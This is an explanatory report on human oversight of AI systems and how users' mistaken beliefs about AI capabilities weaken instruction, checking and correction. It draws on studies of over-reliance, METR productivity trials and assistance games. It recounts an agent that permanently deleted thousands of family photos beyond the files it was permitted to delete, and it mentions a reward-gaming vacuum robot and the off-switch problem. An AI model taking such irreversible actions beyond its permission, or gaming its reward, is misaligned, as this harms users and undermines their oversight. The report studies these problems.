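# Human-in-the-loop instruction and control of AI systems, and what happens when users misunderstand the system

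## What it means to keep a person in the loop, and what this assumes

In a human-in-the-loop system, an AI does most of the work, and a person instructs it and can check, approve, correct or stop what it does. A driver behind the wheel of a car that steers itself is in the loop. So is a programmer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug and reads the changes before accepting them. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by taking actions, such as editing files or driving a car.

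Keeping a person in the loop is an appealing approach to AI safety. Nobody knows how to build a system that never errs, but it may be enough to build one whose errors a person can catch in time. Safety then depends partly on that person. Someone who is wrong about what the system can do, or about what a command will make it do, may give a bad instruction, approve a harmful action or see no reason to step in. This report covers such misunderstandings, not systems that deliberately resist their users.

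### One request, from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an agent on her computer to clean up a folder holding several years of work, including reports, scans, old drafts and a good deal of junk. When she deletes a file herself, it stays in the trash until she empties it, and she assumes the agent's deletions work the same way. But the agent uses the command line, where the usual delete command removes a file without putting it in the trash. The agent deletes whatever looks old or duplicated, including a contract she still needs.

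The loop began before she typed anything, with her mental model, the internal picture of the system that she uses to predict what it can do and how it will respond. Most of that picture was right, since the agent can read file names, move files and delete them. But she wrongly believed that mistakes would be easy to undo, so she wrote a few words instead of listing the files to keep, and she didn't make a copy first.

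The agent then had to decide which operations "clean up" meant. The phrase could mean sorting files into subfolders about as easily as deleting them, and nothing in her message showed that she expected to be able to recover deleted files from the trash. When she checked the result, the folder looked tidy, as she had asked. Had the agent requested permission to delete 200 files, she would probably have given it, because she would have thought she could get them back. A day later she noticed the contract was gone and tried to correct the mistake by telling the agent to restore it. Her instruction was clear, but the agent couldn't carry it out because the contract had been permanently deleted.

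In this story, the instruction, the check and the correction fail together because the user relies on the same false belief at every step. They are meant to be separate safeguards, so that one catches errors another misses.

Something close to this happened in February 2026. NDTV reported that the venture capitalist Nick Davidov had let Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork organise his wife's desktop and delete "temporary office files", and that the agent deleted a folder of more than 15,000 family photographs. It used the terminal, so the files bypassed the trash. In a message quoted by Futurism, the agent said the loss came from a script that ran a forced delete on the photo directory instead of a supposedly separate, empty folder. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*, Davidov later said that Apple's support staff had helped him recover the files through an iCloud feature.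 The agent was mostly at fault, since Davidov had given it permission to delete only temporary office files. But the method of deletion also mattered, because he could have restored the photographs in a minute if they had gone to the trash.

### Comprehension, instruction and control

A standard vocabulary for the human side of this loop comes from a research agenda on how AI might cause human extinction, but it applies equally well to everyday tasks. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) treats the use of AI as delegation and names three human abilities that successful delegation requires. Comprehension is the ability to understand how an AI system works and what it will do. Instruction is the ability to convey to the system what it should do. Control is the ability to keep or regain command of a situation involving the system, especially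 when the person cannot comprehend or instruct it by the means its designers intended. Critch and Krueger define all three as abilities of people rather than properties of machines, partly to keep attention on humans as the ones responsible for what they delegate.

They illustrate the terms with a chief executive, Alice, and her employee Bob. Alice needs some idea of how Bob works and what he can do. She needs to explain her wishes in a way he will understand. She also needs some means of control if he begins to behave erratically, such as the power to revoke his building access or dismiss him. Bob may sincerely want to do what Alice intends and still misread her badly, so she needs this control even if he is loyal.

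Critch and Krueger distinguish control from instruction because a control such as a plug can override whatever has come through the mouse, keyboard or microphone. They accept that pulling the plug can be described as one more instruction, interpreted by the laws of physics, but the plug differs from those other channels in design and purpose. If the folder user types "stop" into the chat window, the same agent that misjudged "clean up" must receive her message, interpret it and act on it. If she instead closes the program or withdraws its access to her files, the result does not depend on interpretation.

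Override has limits. Stopping the agent prevents further deletions but doesn't restore what is already gone, so regaining command of the situation may also require a backup made beforehand. Override also depends on the user knowing that something is going wrong. Critch and Krueger intend control for moments when comprehension fails, but a user whose comprehension has failed completely has no reason to stop the system.

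Comprehension, instruction and control therefore support one another but are not interchangeable. Critch and Krueger expect research on comprehension to help with instruction without replacing it, and research on both to help with control without replacing it. A user might understand exactly how her agent deletes files and still find no setting that sends them to the trash. Instructions are also "bound to fail from time to time", they write, however well the person understands the machine.

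### Where the research programme came from

The idea that safety is largely a matter of this relation between person and machine became a research programme in the mid-2010s. *Unifying Principles and Metrics for Safe and Assistive AI* (Srivastava, 2021) describes AI safety research as the design of systems that people can "safely instruct and control", and cites five works as examples.

In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) set out an agenda that became the basis of an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. They distinguished whether engineers have built a system correctly from whether they have built the right system, and added a third question for when the system is running: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" They thought it desirable for some vehicles and weapons to keep a human in the loop, or "on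 the loop", which usually means supervising without approving each step. In *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, Zilberstein (2015) discussed machines that can work alone only part of the time, such as a Mars rover that goes into a safe mode when it meets an irregularity and waits for engineers on Earth. He wanted such machines to include the human's part in their plans, and to allow for a human who responds late or wrongly.

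The remaining works are more mathematical. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced what researchers now call an assistance game, a model in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows at the start. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), they examined when such a machine would not disable its off switch. Russell summarized these results for a general audience in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*.

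Russell hoped to replace machines that pursue a fixed objective with machines that remain unsure what people want, learn it from them and accept correction. People would not have to state their wishes perfectly in advance, because the machine would treat a correction, or an attempt to switch it off, as information about those wishes. He argued that, at least in simple cases and under reasonable assumptions, one could prove that such a machine benefits the person it serves.

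All of these researchers expected users to be fallible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues began with the fact that people are prone to misstate their objectives. Russell called humans irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, and pointed out that the loser of a chess game did not lose on purpose. But the mathematical work dealt much less with users' ignorance of the machine than with the machine's lack of information about users. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' assistance game, the goal is the only thing that one party knows and the other does not, so the user cannot be mistaken about what the machine's actions do. In the off-switch model, the person judges a proposed action by its true value to her. The trouble for the user with the folder came entirely from uncertainty about the machine's plans, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention as a complication for future work.

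### The assumption about the user

Keeping a person in the loop makes a system safer only if users can form a mental model accurate enough to instruct and correct it. That mental model can be incomplete. People drive safely without knowing how an engine works, and the folder user needed to know only where deleted files go, not how neural networks work.

Users can arguably get such facts in most cases, because modern agents hold conversations, and conversation is a good way to discover a misunderstanding. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, expect dialogue about intentions, abilities and activities to help users correct misconceptions before an agent does something irreversible. They borrow from psychology the notion of common ground, which people build with strangers every day. Here it means a working agreement between user and agent about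 the goal and how the agent will pursue it.

The same researchers also explain why it is hard to build an accurate mental model of an agent. The systems attempt an enormous range of tasks and do some far better than others. Their behaviour varies with the wording of a request, and partly by chance. An agent asked twice for the same chart may fetch the data from an online service one time and generate it from memory the other, so one good result is weak evidence that the next will be good. Developers also change the systems after release, so an accurate mental model can go out of date. Documentation helps less than one might expect. Bansal and colleagues note that the official description of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, ran to more than 60 pages.

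Critch and Krueger add a reason that lies in people. We predict one another largely by putting ourselves in the other person's place, which works because human minds have so much in common but works poorly for machines. Their evidence comes from image classifiers of the late 2010s. In one experiment, changing a single pixel was enough to make a classifier mislabel about 68 per cent of the test images. In another, researchers made a toy turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle from almost every angle. Those classifiers were crude compared with the systems of 2026, and their particular weaknesses are weak evidence about a present-day agent. Critch and Krueger's inference holds up better. They infer from people's surprise at the failures that people's sense of what the classifiers could do had generalised badly too. People are probably more tempted to compare an agent with a human colleague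 when it writes fluent English.

Users also cannot be relied on to ask about a system's limits. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021) observe in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* that most non-experts hesitate to question a new AI tool and often do not know which questions would reveal its limits. The folder user would never have asked where deleted files go, because she thought she knew. They warn that poor understanding of an imperfect system's limits can lead to "unproductive usage" or, in the worst case, "serious accidents". This warning appears in the introduction to an engineering paper, supported by a single citation. It is a reasonable hypothesis, but evidence is needed to show how often either harm occurs.

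### Three errors

"Misunderstanding the system" covers at least three different errors, and a user can make any one of them without the others.

A user may be wrong about a system's capabilities. Verma and colleagues use "capability" to mean something a system can bring about, described by the conditions it needs and the effects it has. A user might believe, for example, that her agent cannot permanently delete a file when it can, or that it can recover a file when it cannot.

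A user may know the system's capabilities well and still be wrong about what a command will cause. Someone can know that an agent is able to erase files permanently, yet expect "clean up this folder" to do no more than create a few subfolders. The user in the story likewise knew that her request might lead to deletions, but was wrong about the state they would leave her files in.

A user may also be wrong about what the system has done. Bansal and colleagues asked ChatGPT to chart some features from a public dataset of leaves, and it drew the chart from simulated data. A user who thought the chart showed real leaves would have been mistaken, even though she was right that ChatGPT can draw charts and had given it a sensible command. The same group describes how a coding agent might fix a bug but also remove an unrelated function, which a user who tests only the fix will not notice.

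These errors call for different remedies. The folder user could not have learned from a complete list of the agent's capabilities which ones "clean up" would trigger. A warning that deletion is permanent would have corrected that misunderstanding, but she still would not have known afterwards that the agent had deleted the contract along with the duplicates. Until she finds out, she has no reason to change her understanding of the agent and will give it the same instruction next time.

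## What people believe AI systems can do, and the effort wasted when they are wrong

Most users learn what an AI system can do by watching it succeed or fail at a few tasks and guessing how it will do on the rest. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes the mental model they form this way as including the system's strengths, weaknesses and error boundaries. The error boundaries matter most in daily use. A user who knows that a translation tool has trouble with idioms can check those and trust the rest. If she knows only that the tool is "quite good", she must either check everything or risk missing errors.

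People can usually guess what else someone can do from one skill they have seen, because humans tend to learn skills in a familiar order. A student who can solve university physics problems can almost certainly do long division, because she learned it on the way to physics. A language model, however, learns from an enormous body of text and doesn't have to learn easy skills before hard ones, so it may solve the physics problems but make mistakes in arithmetic.

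Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had people predict an AI agent's accuracy over rounds of 12 trivia questions, and rewarded close predictions. According to *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), the participants tended to overestimate the agent's abilities when they compared it with themselves. They also showed a "general intelligence bias", picturing the agent as one unified intelligence even when they had evidence to the contrary.

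AI abilities remain uneven despite a good deal of progress. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, tested six models on tasks from the group's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that top its index of benchmark scores. An employer would reasonably expect better work from a human applicant with such scores.

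Professional users notice some of the differences between an agent and a colleague. In *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025), software developers valued the breadth of an agent's knowledge but knew that it did not learn on the job, as they would expect even a junior developer to do. Users who felt less knowledgeable than the agent treated it as an expert partner, while those who felt more knowledgeable treated it as a tool or, at best, a junior partner. Setting expectations this way is risky because the users who defer most are the least able to notice a mistake.

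### How people generalise from a single answer

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) is the most detailed study of how people guess what AI systems can do. Its premise is that a general-purpose model has no fixed set of tasks, so people choose what to give it based on where they think it will succeed.

How well a model performs for a person depends on which questions that person asks. Let t(x) be 1 if the model answers question x correctly and 0 if it does not. A benchmark averages t(x) over a fixed set of questions. For a particular person, performance is the sum of h(x)·t(x), where h(x) is the share of that person's questions that are question x. Because h depends on what the person believes about the model, a better model can raise t on some questions while shifting h toward questions it still gets wrong.

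Vafa and colleagues give an example with two models. The first can do all arithmetic and nothing else. The second can do all arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus, which people normally learn earlier. The second model is at least as good on every question. But suppose a user correctly concludes that the first model is good only for arithmetic, while a few impressive answers persuade her that the second can do any mathematics. If she gives the first model 100 arithmetic questions, it answers them all correctly. If she gives the second model 100 questions in each of the three subjects, it gets 200 right and 100 wrong, an accuracy of 67 per cent on the work she chose for it.

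She has twice as many right answers as before, so she is worse off only if a wrong answer harms her more than a right answer helps. That may not be true for homework, but it usually is in medicine or accounting, especially when she cannot tell which answers are wrong.

To find out how people generalise, the researchers ran an online survey. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. Each participant did this for 15 pairs of questions. The survey gathered 18,972 examples from 79 kinds of task, including law, literature and logic puzzles. People did not change their estimates for most randomly chosen pairs, so the researchers favoured pairs that seemed likely to produce a change. They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict when people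 would revise their estimates. It did so fairly well, which means that people generalise in regular ways. Its predictions also suggest that people give more weight to wrong answers than to right ones. The average predicted chance of a revision was 46 per cent after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one.

Vafa and colleagues used BERT to predict people's expectations of eight models, then scored how well those expectations matched the models' real answers. GPT-4 came first when mistakes and missed opportunities counted equally, scoring 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. But it came last, with 0.379, when users would rely on a model only if they were at least 99 per cent sure of it. GPT-4's many right answers raised people's confidence in it generally, including on questions it would get wrong.

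The finding deserves less weight than it often receives. The best score at the cautious setting was 0.392, from Alpaca, a much smaller and weaker model, and all eight models scored within about 0.01 of each other. At that setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the wrong answers. A score near 0.38 means that people would give a wrong answer a little over a 60 per cent chance of being right, whichever model produced it. People were overconfident about all eight models, and no less so about the larger ones. The beliefs were also predicted, and they followed a single exchange with an unnamed model, whereas real users see many answers and know which product they are using.

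Still, some failures are surprising. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 correctly tracked which football player had ended up in which position after a series of swaps, then failed on a puzzle with almost identical wording. No reasonable person who saw the first answer would have expected the second to be wrong.

### The accuracy users credit to an answer

Users also judge individual answers, and the system's wording influences their judgment. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence, which is the probability it assigns to the answer it picks. Users normally see only the text of the answer, not this probability.

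The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. The researchers chose questions that spanned the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63 per cent of them right. On the multiple-choice questions, participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

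Participants were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives a score of 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about their likely errors, but very little of it reached the participants.

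In a further experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how much doubt they expressed. Participants trusted longer explanations more but were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 on this with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". Expressions of doubt lowered participants' confidence, as one would hope.

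This suggests making the wording of a model's answers match its internal confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the judgements where the two happened to match, participants' confidence became more accurate, but their final answers did not improve. Most had no specialist knowledge, and learning that an answer is doubtful does not provide a better one. The repair is also limited because models are much better at estimating their average error rate than at identifying which answers are wrong, a distinction drawn in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026). In one scenario from that paper, cutting a model's error rate from 25 to 5 per cent means discarding more than half of its correct answers.

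The participants in these experiments were laypeople, and the questions were chosen to be difficult so that the models would often fail. A lawyer asking about her own field would do better. But people often ask an AI system because they do not know the answer, which puts them in much the same position as the participants.

### Knowing how a system works

The evidence is mixed on whether explaining an AI system to its users reduces the problems caused by inaccurate mental models. Several early experiments found that people work better with an AI when they understand it, but *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that the effect is not always consistent.

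*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, April 2026) even found an effect in the wrong direction. In the experiment, 48 people with little knowledge of AI writing assistants used one to write a job application letter. Half first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it worked: a language model produces a list of likely continuations, the program filters the list, and the user sees what remains. The researchers had rigged the assistant so that two of every five suggestions contained a grammar or spelling mistake.

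They expected the better-informed group to catch more of the mistakes. That group understood the system better, according to a short test, and tended to find it easier to use. But its members accepted more flawed suggestions relative to the length of their letters, and their finished letters contained more errors. The difference in errors was moderate, about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The two groups' letters were about equally good in relevance, flow and tone.

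Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation made the assistant look competent, which encouraged too much trust. This is plausible, particularly because the longer video mentioned a filter, which viewers may have taken for a quality check. But the interviews did not settle the matter, since participants in both groups had noticed the mistakes and nobody described knowingly leaving them in. The result is also statistically tentative. The analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory, and the groups differed in their share of native English speakers (42 per cent of the better-informed group and 67 per cent of the other), although a check found no sign that this explained the result. In a pilot with eight people, the difference went the other way. Flawed suggestions made up 22 per cent of those accepted by people who knew only how to use the assistant, and 11 per cent of those accepted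 by people who knew how it worked.

Even so, the longer video in the experiment taught people how the assistant worked but not where it went wrong, which they needed to know to catch its mistakes. A user can understand that a language model predicts likely words and still not know which tasks it will get wrong.

### When an update makes the user wrong

An update can put a user's mental model of an AI out of date. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that it can also make the person and the AI less accurate together, even when it makes the AI more accurate on its own.

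Suppose an AI adviser judges 100 machine parts and is wrong about 20 of them, all made of brass. An inspector who has noticed this checks the brass parts herself and accepts the advice on the rest. If her checks are sound, all 100 final judgements are right. The developer then releases a new adviser that is wrong about only 10 parts, all made of steel, which the old one always judged correctly. The inspector keeps checking brass and trusting the advice on steel, so the team now gets 90 judgements right instead of 100, even though the adviser alone has improved from 80 to 90.

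Bansal, Nushi and colleagues had participants play a game in which they decided whether objects were defective, using recommendations from an AI. Over repeated rounds, participants learned when to rely on the recommendations. An update that made the AI more accurate on its own could still worsen the combined performance of person and AI if it introduced errors where people had learned to trust the AI.

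The researchers proposed a measure of how well what users have learned about a system still holds after an update. It is the share of cases the old system got right that the new system also gets right. In the example above, this is 70 out of 80, or 87.5 per cent. When they tested ordinary retraining on predictions of reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, it did not produce compatible updates. A developer can train a system to avoid new errors by penalising them more heavily than old ones, but this may reduce overall accuracy somewhat.

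The game shows that the effect can occur, but its objects were simple and its errors followed a clear pattern, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be with a modern agent. There is reason to expect the effect with modern agents too. Rismani and colleagues point out that developers change writing assistants so often that it is hard to define a correct mental model of one. In the game, the inspector had a fixed pattern to learn before the update.

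### Relying too much and too little

A wrong belief about a system's abilities causes harm only when someone acts on it. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) gave the two resulting errors their standard names. Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that people fail to monitor it or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, typically when people ignore or turn off an alarm because it has gone off falsely so often. Misuse in this sense is an honest mistake about how far to trust a machine, whereas in discussions of AI policy the word usually means deliberate harm, such as using a model to write malware.

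Misuse of agents often begins when a user delegates a task. Bansal and colleagues warn that a user who does not understand an agent's limits may ask it to do something it cannot do. The attempt is then wasted, and the user spends time reading the result and redoing the job by hand.

People can do worse work with an AI system than without it when they cannot tell which tasks it will get wrong. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, some of whom were given GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, such as developing and marketing a new product, consultants with GPT-4 finished about 12 per cent more tasks, worked about 25 per cent faster and produced work that graders rated far higher. The researchers also wrote a business case that seemed similarly difficult but that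 they knew GPT-4 would tend to get wrong, because the figures in a spreadsheet were misleading without details from interviews. About 84 per cent of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with between 60 and 70 per cent of those with GPT-4. A short training in how to use the model did not prevent the drop.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model might well solve that case. The lesson about users still applies, though. These were well-educated people doing their own kind of work, and they had no obvious sign that the task was beyond GPT-4's abilities.

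There is much less evidence of disuse. One small example comes from *Behavior Latticing* (2026), a study of a system that infers what its users want and proposes actions to help them. One participant, a frequent user of language models, thought the proposed actions would be useful, but her earlier experience made her doubt that the agent could carry them out. It is unknown whether she was right. This is a common problem in measuring disuse, because failed tasks can be counted, but when a user never asks, neither she nor a researcher finds out how much time the agent would have saved. The survey by Vafa and colleagues found that people seem to revise their expectations more readily after a failure than after a success, which gives some reason to think disuse is common.

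### Forecast, belief and measurement

The clearest measurement of effort lost to a mistaken belief about AI comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

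They forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and after the study they believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent. In fact, the tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. Outside experts also expected AI to save time, with economists predicting a saving of 39 per cent and machine learning researchers 38 per cent.

| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
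| Programmers' belief afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The programmers did not have to use AI on the tasks where it was allowed. Becker and colleagues observe that if the programmers had known it was slowing them down, they would have stopped using it, and the effect should have been no worse than zero. The paper lists over-optimism about AI among five likely causes of the slowdown. Relying on a tool for this reason is misuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense. Screen recordings show that the programmers wrote less code themselves and spent some of their time prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions. One reported that he had "wasted at least an hour" on a problem with AI before he discarded everything and solved it alone.

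Other causes of the slowdown had little to do with belief. The projects were old and very large, averaging more than a million lines of code, and the programmers knew things about them that the AI did not. Some said that being in an experiment had led them to use AI more than they normally would. Some found working with AI less tiring, and a person may reasonably accept slower work if it is easier, but that would not explain why they thought they had been faster.

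The trial covered 16 programmers using tools from the first half of 2025, and its estimate of the extra time tasks took with AI ranges from 2 to 39 per cent, so it is not a reliable description of programming today. METR tried to update it with a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 programmers, 10 of them from the first. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why this attempt partly failed. By then many programmers refused to do half their work without AI. Of those who did join, between 30 and 50 per cent admitted leaving out some of the tasks for which they most wanted AI. The trial therefore missed much of the work on which AI would have helped most. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made programmers even more selective.

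The results tentatively suggest that AI saved time. Returning programmers took 18 per cent less time with AI (range: 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and newcomers took 4 per cent less (range: 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more) (METR, 2026). Both ranges include no effect. METR still thinks that AI was probably speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year before, and that the true gain was probably larger than these estimates.

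Meanwhile, people have begun to report far larger gains from AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the change in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Part of the difference may be real, since people use a fast tool for things that were not worth doing before, such as making an attractive dashboard for data that nobody much needs. Seven respondents claimed on at least two measures that their work had become at least ten times as valuable. METR could inspect the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change.

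### Whether experience corrects the beliefs

Experience with the systems did little to correct mistaken beliefs or reduce wasted effort in the 2025 trial. The programmers estimated beforehand that AI would save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards that it had saved 20 per cent, although it had actually slowed them down. Those who had used Cursor before the study were slowed about as much as those who had not, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Becker and colleagues leave open the possibility that much longer experience would help.

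The most likely reason is the lack of feedback. A programmer does each task only once, so if she finishes it in two hours with AI, she never finds out that she could have done it alone in 100 minutes. The participants in the defective-objects game, however, could compare the AI's advice with the outcome in each round, and they learned when to trust it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), a companion study by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, found that people learned an error boundary more easily if a simple rule described it and if the AI failed consistently. Language models are too inconsistent for their errors to meet either condition.

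Some users also stop learning early. According to *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, first expectations tend to anchor how people interpret later experience, and users of voice assistants often keep a simple mental model, probably because the devices make it hard to discover what else they can do. The paper also cites an experiment by Do and colleagues in which people who had to reason deliberately about an AI system gained a more accurate idea of what it knew. Requiring users to think about a system may therefore improve their understanding more than time spent using it.

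Users appear, however, to be better at judging which tasks suit AI than at judging how much it helps. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed data from the second trial and estimated a time saving of 6 per cent overall, but 12 per cent on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The programmers made these predictions before they knew whether they could use AI. The reanalysis is subject to the gaps in METR's data, but it suggests that programmers can usefully rank their own tasks even when they misjudge the total saving.

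Learning about the evidence may also help people correct their estimates, which practice does not. In METR's survey, its own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR weakly favors the explanation that they knew about the 2025 trial and had made their estimates more accurate, but says they may have overcorrected or may do different work.

Users have to keep updating what they know about AI systems as the systems change. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. The pilot had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how much either model helps. But a user who had learned which jobs were not worth giving to Opus 4.6 would be wrong about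 many of them with Fable 5, and her caution would lead to disuse.

A change of model can also make a false belief true. In early 2025, METR's programmers thought AI was saving them about a fifth of their time, when it was slowing them down by about that much. A later estimate found that AI saved the ten who came back 18 per cent of their time. That estimate is very uncertain, but if it is roughly right, their belief became true because the tools improved, without their learning anything about where the tools fail.

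## How a system works out what its user wants

No instruction states everything a user wants, even when she understands the system well. Critch and Krueger give the example of a chief executive who asks an employee to help increase the company's profits. She hopes he will do it without plotting to replace her with a better executive or robbing a competitor's bank account. She would never think to mention either, and she could not list everything else she hopes he will avoid. He has to infer what to avoid from what he knows about her and about how companies work.

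People fill gaps in one another's requests so easily that they hardly notice them. Leahy and Siu (2024), in *Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)*, observe that most people asked to fetch an object will do so quietly if they see a sleeping baby, even if no one mentions the baby. Someone asked for milk will look in the refrigerator, or find a kitchen if there is no refrigerator nearby. A robot's designers have to supply this knowledge. Because adults seldom put such expectations into words, Leahy and Siu looked for them partly in studies of infants, who are still forming them.

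Language models have learned much of this general knowledge from text. They are more likely to lack facts about one user's circumstances, such as which old draft in her folder is a contract she still needs.

Critch and Krueger describe the task as balancing literal obedience against independent judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a vacuum robot that is rewarded for each bit of dirt it cleans up, so it earns the most by dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again. But a system that departs too freely from its instructions is hardly safer. One way to strike this balance is to treat what the user says and does as evidence of what she wants, and to work out how strong that evidence is.

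### The assistance game

The assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, expresses this idea mathematically. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goal from her behaviour, assuming that she pursues it efficiently and that the machine only watches. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in using the ordinary method for an assistant. First, a robot that learned its owner's goals by watching her in the morning might adopt the goal of getting coffee for itself. Second, making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it, since a good teacher would also explain the steps and show where the spare coffee is.

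In the assistance game, the machine's aim is always to get the person what she wants, and both of them act. The game has these parts:

- S, the possible states of the world.
- A^H and A^R, the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), the probability that the world moves to state s′ after both have acted in state s.
- Θ, the possible values of a parameter θ that describes what the person wants. Only she knows the true value.
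- R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), the reward, which is the same for both players.
- P₀, the probabilities of each starting state and value of θ, which both players know.
- γ, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones.

At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions and see what the other has done. The world then moves to its next state. Because the players share the reward, both gain when the person teaches and the machine learns, although the rules of the game don't require either.

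Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with a person and a robot making office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. She goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. The robot starts by treating all values of θ as equally likely. When it sees two staples, it can rule out values of 1/3 and above, and the remaining values average 1/6. At that average, 90 staples are worth 75 and 50 of each are worth 50, so the robot makes staples.

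The person can sometimes do better by making something other than her favourite. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each item is worth 1.00. Suppose the robot assumes that she always makes her favourite. If she makes two staples, the robot can infer only that θ is below 0.5, and it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on the items she makes but gains 4.1 on the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to behave this way, and that a system built to watch an expert at work will misread them.

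The game is hard to solve for anything much larger. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the machine can play optimally by tracking only the current state and its current probabilities for θ. This makes the game exponentially easier to solve than most games of its type, but it can still be very hard. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work was mostly limited to small grids, about ten or fewer parameters, and goals such as collecting lemons. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) solves the game exactly and fast enough for real-time use, but only when a single step can settle the machine's uncertainty.

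*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a repeated version of the game, in which the person and the machine learn to approach at least 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of the reward that the best joint strategy would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. For a request as open as "clean up this folder", the assistance game is therefore more useful as a description of the problem than as a program to run.

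### What an action tells the machine

The machine learns about θ through Bayes' rule. After seeing the person take action a in state s, it updates its probabilities:

P(θ | a, s) ∝ P(a | s, θ) × P(θ)

P(θ) is the probability the machine assigned to a goal before the action. P(a | s, θ) is the probability that a person with that goal would take action a in state s. The machine multiplies the two for each goal and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

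The machine cannot observe P(a | s, θ). Its designers have to assume something about how people choose. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, use a common assumption:

P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(Q(s, a; θ) / τ)

Here Q is the total reward the person can expect if she takes action a and then acts as well as possible. The number τ sets how erratic she is, from nearly always taking the best action when τ is close to zero to acting almost at random when it is very large. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine served a teaching user best when it expected her to be somewhat erratic. It learned nothing from her if it expected random behaviour. If it expected her to act perfectly, many different goals led it to expect the same behaviour, so she could not show which one she had.

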